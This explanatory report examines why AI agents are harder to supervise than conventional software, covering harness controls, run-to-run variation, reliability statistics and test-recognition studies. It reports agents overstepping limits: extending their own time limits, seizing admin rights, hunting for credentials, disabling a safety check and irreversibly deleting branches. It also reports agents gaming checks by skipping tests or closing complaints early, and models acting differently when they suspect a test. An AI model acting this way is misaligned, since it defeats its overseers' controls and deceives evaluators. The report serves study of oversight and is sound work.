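# Why AI agents are harder to supervise than conventional software

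## What an AI agent is and how ordinary software is supervised

An AI agent is a language model combined with tools and other software. It works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as running code, querying a database or sending an email. Organisations already use agents to write software, answer customers and handle office work. This report explains why agents are harder to supervise than the software those organisations have run for decades.

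Programmers set the steps of a conventional program before it runs, so people can read the program, test it and keep it unchanged. An AI agent chooses its steps as it runs, so there is no equivalent list to read in advance. Its steps can differ between two runs of the same task, and they depend on the text it has gathered along the way. Checks before release therefore cover less of what an agent will do, and supervision depends more on monitoring it as it acts.

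According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), there is no consensus on what defines an agent, though most agents plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The model's discretion is the important part of this definition for supervision.

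### The agent loop

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a company that asks an agent to prepare a quarterly report. The agent may read customer records, query financial databases, search the web for data on competitors, draw charts and email the result. The request can be a single sentence that does not specify which records to open, which websites to trust or who should receive the email.

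A simple loop turns that sentence into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Applied to the quarterly report, it would run as follows:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the manager's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
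2. The model processes the prompt and produces text. This is either a final message to the manager or a tool call, meaning a request to act outside the model. The first tool call might be a query for last quarter's sales.
3. The harness runs the query. The model has no direct connection to the database and can only produce the text of a request.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
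5. The model produces its next tool call in the light of that result. The cycle continues until the model produces a message with no tool call in it, and control returns to the manager.

An agent's final message can be a poor guide to what the agent did. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited, and that one turn of the conversation could include hundreds of tool calls. The manager might see only one request and one reply ("The report is finished and I have sent it"), even though the agent took several hundred actions in between.

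Kaptein and colleagues call the full series of steps the execution path, and they record each step as a type of action with its input and output. The paths they have seen range from a handful of steps to thousands. Earlier steps also affect later ones, because the result of an early query becomes part of the text the model uses when it later writes an email. Reading a database is usually harmless, and so is sending an email. But reading confidential sales figures and then emailing someone outside the company may be a leak, and a reviewer who looks at either step alone can't see that.

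### The harness and memory

Because the model can act only through the harness, the harness is an obvious place to put controls. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report from the United Nations University in Macau, defines the harness by four functions: it stands between the model's output and any outside action, keeps track of the work from one model call to the next, limits which actions the model may take, and holds memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. In the loop above, a permission check would sit between steps 2 and 3, where ordinary code can refuse a tool call before it runs. Every harness Liu reviewed also limits how many times the loop can repeat.

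The harness affects how well an agent performs as well as what it may do. Liu cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that varies the harness while keeping the tasks and files the same, and reports that changing the harness can change how a task ends. A test of the model alone is therefore weak evidence about the agent a company installs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that even a well-trained model can be attacked through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. A harness also does not necessarily restrict every tool the agent uses through it. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin explains that tools from other suppliers fall outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

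A second constraint is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account when it produces its next step. Each pass through the loop adds text, so a long task eventually fills the window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model summarises its history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool results. It then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that heavy compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later. In the quarterly-report case, the summary might omit the manager's early remark that one customer's figures are confidential.

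Compaction also makes an agent's work harder to reconstruct. Codex's current method encrypts part of the compacted history it returns, so the user cannot read it. Someone investigating a bad decision at step 200 may have a complete list of actions and still not know what information the model had then. Liu recommends that institutions keep compaction summaries as records and, where a vendor returns only an unreadable block, at least note which model and settings produced it.

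Agents can also keep notes in files outside the context window and load them later. This memory lets an agent continue a task for hours or resume it in a new session. It can also change the agent's behaviour without anyone editing its code.

### A program, a workflow and an agent

Not every system that contains a language model is an agent, and a company could automate its quarterly report in at least three ways.

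The oldest way to automate a sales report is with a fixed program. A programmer writes code that reads certain tables, adds up sales by region, fills in a template and emails it to a list of addresses. If somebody renames a table, the program probably stops with an error. Anyone who can read the code can find out who will receive the report.

A workflow puts model calls at fixed points in such a program. The code still fetches the same tables and uses the same addresses, but a model writes the commentary beneath each chart. The commentary may be wrong or misleading, but the model cannot open the complaints database or add a recipient because the code provides no way to do either.

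With an agent, the company supplies a goal and a set of tools, and the model produces the sequence of steps. If a table is missing, the agent can look for the figures elsewhere. Companies use agents for this flexibility, but it also means the supervisor has no sequence to inspect beforehand.

Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) is the usual source for the distinction between the last two designs. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools. The guide advises developers to choose the simplest design that works, and recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It also warns that autonomy raises costs and lets errors compound, and recommends extensive testing in sandboxes. Liu draws the same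 distinction by what the developer controls. Workflow code specifies the sequence of steps, while harness code specifies the conditions under which the model may choose a sequence.

Real systems often mix the two. IMDA states, without giving figures, that most agent systems in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy, and Liu describes production systems in which a workflow calls an agent at particular points. A company could let an agent research the quarterly report and leave the mailing to ordinary code with a fixed list of addresses. Anyone could then look up who receives the report. Some of the difficulty of supervising agents thus comes from how much of a task the designer hands over.

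### What the supervision of conventional software relies on

Conventional practice is well documented for medical devices, because faulty software in them can injure people and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published what it expects of manufacturers. Most of the FDA's 2002 *General Principles of Software Validation* still applies. The FDA's later *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* replaces only the section on production equipment and quality-system software.

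Validation starts from a specification, a document that states what the software must do. The FDA says that manufacturers cannot complete validation without one, because it is the baseline against which they compare everything else. This assumes that people can describe correct behaviour in advance, in enough detail to check it, which is realistic for a dose calculation but much harder for a task like "prepare a good quarterly report".

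Tests then compare the software with the specification. A test result is useful only if the program behaves the same way on the same input tomorrow, and on every machine that runs it. Under the FDA's definition of validation, software must fulfil its requirements "consistently", and the agency notes that manufacturers can easily make thousands of copies that work exactly like the original. One set of tests can therefore cover every copy.

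Manufacturers also review changes. The FDA expects a developer to analyse how any change, however small, affects the whole system and to retest the parts it might have disturbed. This approach is based on the assumption that software's behaviour changes only when somebody changes the software, so controlling changes also controls behaviour. Security practice is partly based on the same idea. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of current US government recommendations, advises organisations to protect every component of their software from tampering and unauthorised access.

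Access permissions limit the damage if something goes wrong. A reporting program, for example, might be able to read the sales tables but not change them. Whoever grants the permissions has to know which resources the task needs and trust the program to use its access only as its code specifies. A reviewer can check how a fixed program will use its access by reading the code.

Logs and repeatable faults help engineers find out what went wrong. An engineer reads the log, recreates the conditions, reproduces the fault, fixes the code and confirms that the fault is gone. Booth and colleagues want developers to address root causes too, so that similar weaknesses do not return. This work depends on the same conditions producing the same fault, and on engineers being able to trace the log to an instruction that explains it. The log must also make sense to its reader. Manheim and Homewood (2025),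 in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that an audit of logs works only if the auditors can identify what happened.

None of these assumptions holds perfectly for conventional software. The FDA says that most software is too complex to test exhaustively, and that even short programs can be very hard to understand fully. Branching, where a program follows different instructions for different inputs, may hide a defect until long after release, and a seemingly trivial edit can cause serious problems elsewhere in the program. Manheim and Homewood say that developers of complex systems very often do not understand the effects of changes to their own code. Large banking and telephone systems also sometimes behave in ways their operators do not expect.

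When conventional software does something unexpected, an engineer can usually, with enough effort, find the instructions in its code that produced the behaviour. An agent has code too, but no line in the harness explains why the agent sent the quarterly report to one address and not another. The model produced that choice by applying its weights, the very large set of numbers set during training, to the text in its context window at that moment.

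### Four components of oversight

If advance checks cover less, people need a clear idea of what supervision during and after a run involves. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components. Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the system can do, where it fails and what it is for. Observation is seeing and interpreting the intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as the final output. Control is the means of directing the system, such as limiting its data access or requiring confirmation before certain actions. Intervention is pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the work, during or after a run, before errors compound.

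Manheim and Homewood define oversight more narrowly, separating it from control. Control acts before or while a system runs to prevent failures, while oversight mostly detects and corrects them or works at the level of policy. This distinction is useful for assigning responsibilities within an organisation, but Passi and Singh's broader sense suits agents better because the person using an agent often has to handle both control and oversight at once.

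Intervention depends on the other three components. A manager with a stop button must know that the agent can email people outside the company, notice that it is about to, and have the authority and time to prevent it. In the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most emphasis on intervention, some on control, and less on knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

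Passi and Singh trace many failures to what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. The model has to turn a goal into a plan, and the harness and tools then have to carry it out. Either step can go wrong. The manager who wants a quarterly report may mean invoiced revenue, while the agent plans a report on signed contracts. Or the plan may be right, but a database query fails halfway through and the agent uses older figures for the missing data. The finished report could look equally professional in both cases.

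The gap exists because the user lets an agent choose which procedure to follow, whereas a fixed program carries out the one it was given. Checking the result does not necessarily reveal how the agent made that choice. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent used one fly to represent a whole group and still produced an average within the permitted margin of error. A fixed program can also reach an acceptable number by a bad method, but its method stays the same until somebody edits the code. One careful review of the quarterly calculation therefore serves for later quarters as well, while an agent may calculate the figure differently next time.

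## Steps chosen at run time and the limits of testing

If a company tests its quarterly-report agent once and gets a correct report, it knows only that the agent worked on that run. Given the same request again, the agent may query the tables in a different order, search another website or finish in half as many steps. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the agent's behaviour at design time, because "there is no single behavior to verify". Testers can still estimate how often an agent fails, but they need many runs, and the estimate holds only under conditions like those of the test.

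### Why two runs differ

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical text.

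In practice, language models often give different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

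The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Since the batch size varies with traffic, other people's requests can change the text a user receives. The rounding differences are tiny and change the text only where two tokens are almost equally probable, but a long text has many such places.

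Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts then matched. The change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, for another serving program.

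Repeatable output helps an engineer reproduce a fault, but it doesn't make an agent predictable. If the manager changes one word of the request, a repeatable system may follow a different path, and it will then follow that path every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on five rewordings of each task that kept its meaning. Some models handled the rewordings well, while others became much less accurate, especially on open-ended tasks that required web research.

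The agent's surroundings also change between runs. A web search may return different pages, the sales table may have new rows, or a service may time out. Each result enters the prompt, so after the first pass through the loop, even a perfectly repeatable model may be working from different text.

Small differences can then grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how rounding differences in the first few tokens can lead a reasoning model into a different chain of thought and change its accuracy. In an agent, a different early thought may produce a different tool call, whose result becomes part of every later prompt. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models. When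 two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases. However, even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so the runs had few later steps at which to diverge.

### Why testers cannot cover every path

An agent that can choose among five actions at each of 20 steps has 5^20 possible paths, or about 9.5 × 10^13. At a million runs per second, trying each path once would take three years, and a real agent run can last minutes. The figure also counts only types of action, so "send an email" is a single action although the agent could write anything to anyone.

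The calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because agents don't choose at random. When Yagubyan ran each task ten times, agents used an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences of tools, depending on the model. Testers will therefore see the common paths quickly, but rare ones are harder to find. A path that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of turning up in 100 tests, but a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day should expect it roughly every ten days.

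Conventional programs also have too many paths to test. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^20 paths, about a million. Testers deal with this partly by measuring branch coverage, the share of decision outcomes that at least one test has exercised. Twenty decisions have only 40 outcomes, and in the best case two tests reach them all, one taking "yes" every time and the other "no". Full coverage shows that the tests tried every branch, but it doesn't prove the program correct, because a fault may appear only with a particular combination of outcomes.

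Branch coverage works because the source code lists the decisions. An agent's harness has branches too, such as "if the output contains a tool call, run it", and a tester can cover all of them. But the choice between searching the web and querying the sales table happens inside the model, where no such list exists, so a tester cannot calculate what share of the agent's behaviour the tests have reached.

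Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing multi-step behaviour thoroughly costs far more than testing single replies, and that most organisations deploying agents cannot afford reliable coverage.

### Measuring consistency

Testers can run the same tasks repeatedly and count the successes. The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass^k = p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding on all of eight attempts.

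Developers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is above 99.99%. This measure is useful when there is a way to identify a successful attempt, as tests can for a piece of code. It is of little use to a company whose agent issues refunds, because every attempt reaches a customer.

An average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k. Suppose one agent always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of completing each task. Both average 90%, but pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, is 90% for the first and 43% for the second. The first would be much easier to supervise, because the company could find the tenth task and give it to a person. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*,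 therefore calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

They also warn against estimating an agent's chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts by raising its observed success rate to the eighth power. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at a task, this shortcut gives 43%. The standard unbiased method gives 35%, which is the share of all possible sets of eight attempts drawn from those 20 that contain only successes. The shortcut's estimate is too high on average because overestimating the success rate raises its eighth power by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

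*FinancialAuditBench (2026)*, a benchmark of financial auditing tasks, has results for eight runs of each model:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance on every task, it would succeed on all eight attempts only about 5% of the time. The measured rate is 44%, which means that its failures cluster on particular tasks. This helps a supervisor who can identify those tasks. The last two rows show that models with similar averages can differ greatly in consistency. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash do almost equally well on a single attempt, but Gemini completes some tasks every time, while Kimi does so on practically none.

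*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test called Thinkingbox, with 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times in conversation with a simulated user. Automatic checks then examined the company's final records, including any changes the agent should not have made. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and scored 47.5% on the all-20 measure. Kimi K3 scored 57.4% and 17.6%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 51.7% and 10.9%, though it succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks. The all-20 figures are probably a little high because Li and colleagues used the shortcut described above.

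Smaller tests also found that agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. In *Bank-World (2026)*, with 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each, a Claude Opus model passed six tasks every time, failed eight every time and had mixed results on the other 11. A Gemini model had mixed results on 19 tasks and failed the other six every time. In *SWE Atlas (2026)*, the share of tasks that coding agents solved at least once in three attempts was typically two to three times the share they solved on all three.

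It is less clear whether better models will solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues compared models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times and scoring its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, while three successes out of five score 0.04. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in different orders. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so agents at ordinary settings may vary more.

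Their evidence is limited to two benchmarks, with one harness design for each, and they had to discard 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Some apparent agent failures are therefore caused by errors in the test. They acknowledge that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

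### When variation is harmless

One could argue that none of this matters if the work is right. Two accountants would also prepare the quarterly report in different orders, and nobody would object if both reports were correct.

Yagubyan's results support part of this reply. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments, meaning the details they filled in, such as search terms, date formats and the wording of messages. Failure was significantly linked to variation in the sequence of tools, but not to variation in the arguments. The half of the cases with more consistent sequences were correct 90% of the time, against 61% for the other half. This difference is partly built into the scoring, since a run counted as correct only if it used all the required tools. The results also come from models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 generation.

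A change in a tool call's arguments can cause harm, because arguments include details such as an email's recipient or the amount of a refund. Searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" may make no difference, but two similar email addresses could belong to different people.

The reply also does not explain the low pass^k scores. The Thinkingbox checks accept any route that leaves the records in the right state with no unwanted changes, so the scores reflect variation in whether the agent did the job rather than harmless variation in its steps.

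For runs that end well, the reply holds when the final check covers everything the user cares about. One example is a coding agent that rewrites a function inside a sandbox, if the tests are thorough and the company keeps only the function. Rabanser and colleagues add the example of brainstorming, where people want different answers each time, and point out that an agent that can try several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles.

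Checking only the final result fails when the steps themselves have effects. An agent may produce a correct report after opening personnel files it didn't need or sending figures to an outside service, so some rules depend on earlier steps as well as the current one. The steps also matter when they are the main reason to trust the answer. A biologist who knew that the laboratory agent had measured only one fly would not have relied on its average. Auditors have a similar difficulty because the agent's sequence of actions varies, which leaves them no standard procedure to check each case against.

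### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the company runs its agent n times and sees no failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred runs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%, and a thousand support a claim that it is below about 0.3%.

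To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a company needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, these take 5,000 hours for a single version of the agent. If one run fails, the company needs about 47,000 runs in total. Even 30,000 runs without a failure leave some doubt, because an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs would complete them all successfully about one time in 20.

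A short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation is too rough for so few runs. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual estimate of statistical error falls to zero when every attempt succeeds, which can make a short perfect record look conclusive.

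Other industries could not prove their safety by testing alone either. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without such an error to demonstrate. Aviation regulators also require flight-critical software to run deterministically. Engineers can therefore analyse the design for evidence that it is safe, but an agent's developers have much less design to analyse.

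The rule of three also relies on assumptions that tend to fail in deployment, including that the test runs resemble the agent's real work. If the 30,000 runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 300 times each, they provide little evidence about any other task. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu of 20 tasks attempted 20 times each, treating the 400 results as independent evidence about the wider range of tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, while the correct figure was 0.073, almost three times as large. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would not have removed the difference.

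Runs must also be independent and have the same failure rate. In a company, one renamed table could make hundreds of runs fail on the same afternoon, and an attacker who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly. The agent must stay the same too, but its model, tools and memory may all change after release.

Testing also depends on the grader catching every failure. In the Thinkingbox tests, many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a grader that relied on the closing message could have missed them. If a grader misses half of all failures, 30,000 runs with no detected failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000.

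### Models that recognise tests

Finally, the rule depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in use. A conventional program does so unless someone writes code to detect the test, but language models can often distinguish tests from real use without such code.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. The score was the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

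A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may notice it without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between detecting a test and behaving differently in it among open models, though it examined only one model's behaviour in depth.

Evidence from more recent models is more worrying. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment was quick and used a single environment, and the author calls it tentative.

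*SayDo (2026)*, which tests models that control robots, found a similar pattern without any added line. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The comparison doesn't establish that suspicion caused the safer behaviour. In one episode the model wrote that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then went ahead with the task.

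Tests of ability can also become unreliable when a model recognizes them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and decrypted the answers.

Agents can behave better or worse in tests than in real use, so no single correction will convert test results into real failure rates. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results when the description was correct and worsened them when it was wrong. The models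 may have misjudged what the testers wanted.

Testers also cannot rely on models to say when they suspect a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models and found that their internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to questions from an honesty test contained no sign that it recognised the test. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment, because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

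Developers can look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's investigators did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. OpenAI has started to directly track the difference between tests and real use. That requires records of real use, which a company does not have for a new agent until people are using it.

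## How agents respond to obstacles and unclear instructions

An agent that meets an obstacle often decides what to do next without asking anyone. This is useful because real work often involves renamed files, failed connections and vague requests. But the agent may work around a problem in a way nobody would have approved.

### Recovering from an error

If someone has renamed the sales table, a fixed program stops, but the quarterly-report agent can read the error message, list the tables in the database and query one with a similar name.

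Suppose instead that the query fails because the agent's account has no permission to read the table. The model receives this error as a line of text too. If the agent again looks for another route, it could find an old copy of the table in a shared folder, or a colleague's password in a settings file. The renamed table was an accident, but someone may have deliberately restricted who can see these figures. The agent has to infer the difference from the message and its context, and error messages rarely include the reason for a restriction.

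When an agent recovers from an error, it can also depart from the plan the user saw. Passi and Singh point out that an agent's steps and assumptions can change quickly as it meets errors and fills gaps. A manager who approves a plan may be supervising a different one within minutes.

The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research, was an early example of an agent that both failed to recover from errors and overreached. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that coding errors kept the system from carrying out five of twelve research ideas, and that it often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. These failures wasted time but did little other harm.

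Sakana's developers let the system write and run code in a sandbox, with a two-hour limit on each run. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces their account of the overreach. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. Raising a time limit is an ordinary fix on a programmer's own machine, but this limit was one of the developers' controls, and it was in code that the system could change.

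A later research system, *CodeScientist* (2025), runs each experiment in a container that stops it if it exceeds the time limit. Its instructions also allow the model to shrink the experiment to fit, for example by using half the data and noting the change. They warn against another shortcut, which the time limit does not prevent: when the model was unsure how to implement a procedure, it often wrote code that faked it.

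### Why training rewards persistence

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the outcome, an attempt that succeeds by breaking the rules scores as well as one that follows them.

Suppose an agent is trained with a grader that gives 1 for success and 0 for anything else, and a task has no legitimate solution. An agent that stops and explains the problem scores 0. A workaround that passes the grader one time in 20 scores 0.05 on average, so training favours the workaround. To reverse this, the developer must penalise the workaround or give credit for stopping.

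OpenAI found a flawed training task while investigating a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems. The task told an agent to publish a post with a particular update time, but the website it had to use offered no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine and changed the time directly, and the grader rewarded it. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. During one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the incident, agents increasingly tried to probe off-limits parts of the environment.

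Developers often want agents to find efficient shortcuts, so penalising every unexpected route would not work. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes it hard to draw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable routes. Its response includes more graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Four causes of dangerous action

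Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier for blocking dangerous actions, gives four reasons why an agent might take one. Applied to the quarterly report, they would look like this:

1. Overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. It cannot open the sales table, so it uses a password it happened to find.
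2. An honest mistake. The agent misjudges what an action will affect. It deletes what it takes for its own temporary table, but the whole sales team uses that table.
3. Planted instructions, also known as prompt injection. An attacker hides text in a web page or file, and the agent follows it. While researching competitors, it reads a page telling AI agents to email their sales data to an outside address, and does so.
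4. A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own, perhaps by altering the report so that the company keeps using it. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see this in practice, though it checks for it in every model it releases.

Overreach can be hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile. The steps can look ordinary, as they do in two cases adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log.

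In the first, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software. Programmers keep local branches on their own computers and remote branches on a server, which they often share with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

Listing the branches changes nothing, and an engineer would also do it before tidying up. A pattern is a sensible way to handle many names at once, and deletion is a normal meaning of "clean up". But the user might have meant only the local branches, and never said how old a branch had to be. The agent settled both questions by choosing a command whose deletions could not be undone.

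In the second case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs on the system, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This could have ended a colleague's work if the match was wrong, though looking up a missing detail is usually helpful and the closest match will often be right. A reviewer reading the list of actions would see a search followed by a cancellation, but no sign that the agent had guessed which job to cancel.

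A careful human assistant would probably have asked "which branches?" or "which job?". An agent can ask too, but questions interrupt users, who don't want to be asked about every small detail. The agent therefore needs to recognise when a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

Both cases began with an unclear request, but others in the log began with an obstacle. One agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials. Another tried to release software, failed a safety check and tried again with the check turned off. These actions can be mistaken for competent work because retrying with different settings is a standard way to deal with errors.

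The four causes also overlap. Anthropic's log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, though it also sounds like an honest mistake. An outside observer often cannot tell whether an agent misunderstood a boundary or knowingly crossed it. Blocking the action works in either case, but the developer needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat.

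### Successful tasks that break the user's expectations

Users can be unhappy with how an agent did a task even when the result is good. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) calls this delegation regret. Participants in its study of a general-purpose agent generally rated the results as successful but regretted that the agent had acted without authorisation. The regret was strongest in an email task. Even users who had explicitly asked for an action expected the agent to ask for separate approval before the final step. In a planning task, several were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule in their files without telling them.

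*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of such complaints. The researchers used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for accounts of agents departing from users' expectations about how to do a task. They excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do it. They found 6,623 failure reports in 4,367 posts and sorted the reports into 23 types.

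The most common type, with 15.4% of reports, was an agent that kept running without making progress. In 13.0% of reports, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan. Agents did work outside the task in 7.5% of reports and took consequential actions without permission in 4.2%. Two agents met the measure of success without achieving its purpose. One was asked to make failing tests pass and marked them to be skipped. The other raised its score for resolving customer complaints by closing them before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed.

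The reports cannot show how often agents fail. People choose what to post, are more likely to write about something frustrating or unusual, and can't report failures they didn't notice. The posts also come mostly from programmers, and the language model that sorted them missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample. The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of the total, but this isn't a failure rate, because posts don't match tasks one to one and many describe no particular task.

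Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five types of failure and said whether they had experienced them. The answers differed greatly from the pattern on Reddit:

| Type of failure | Share of Reddit failure reports | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
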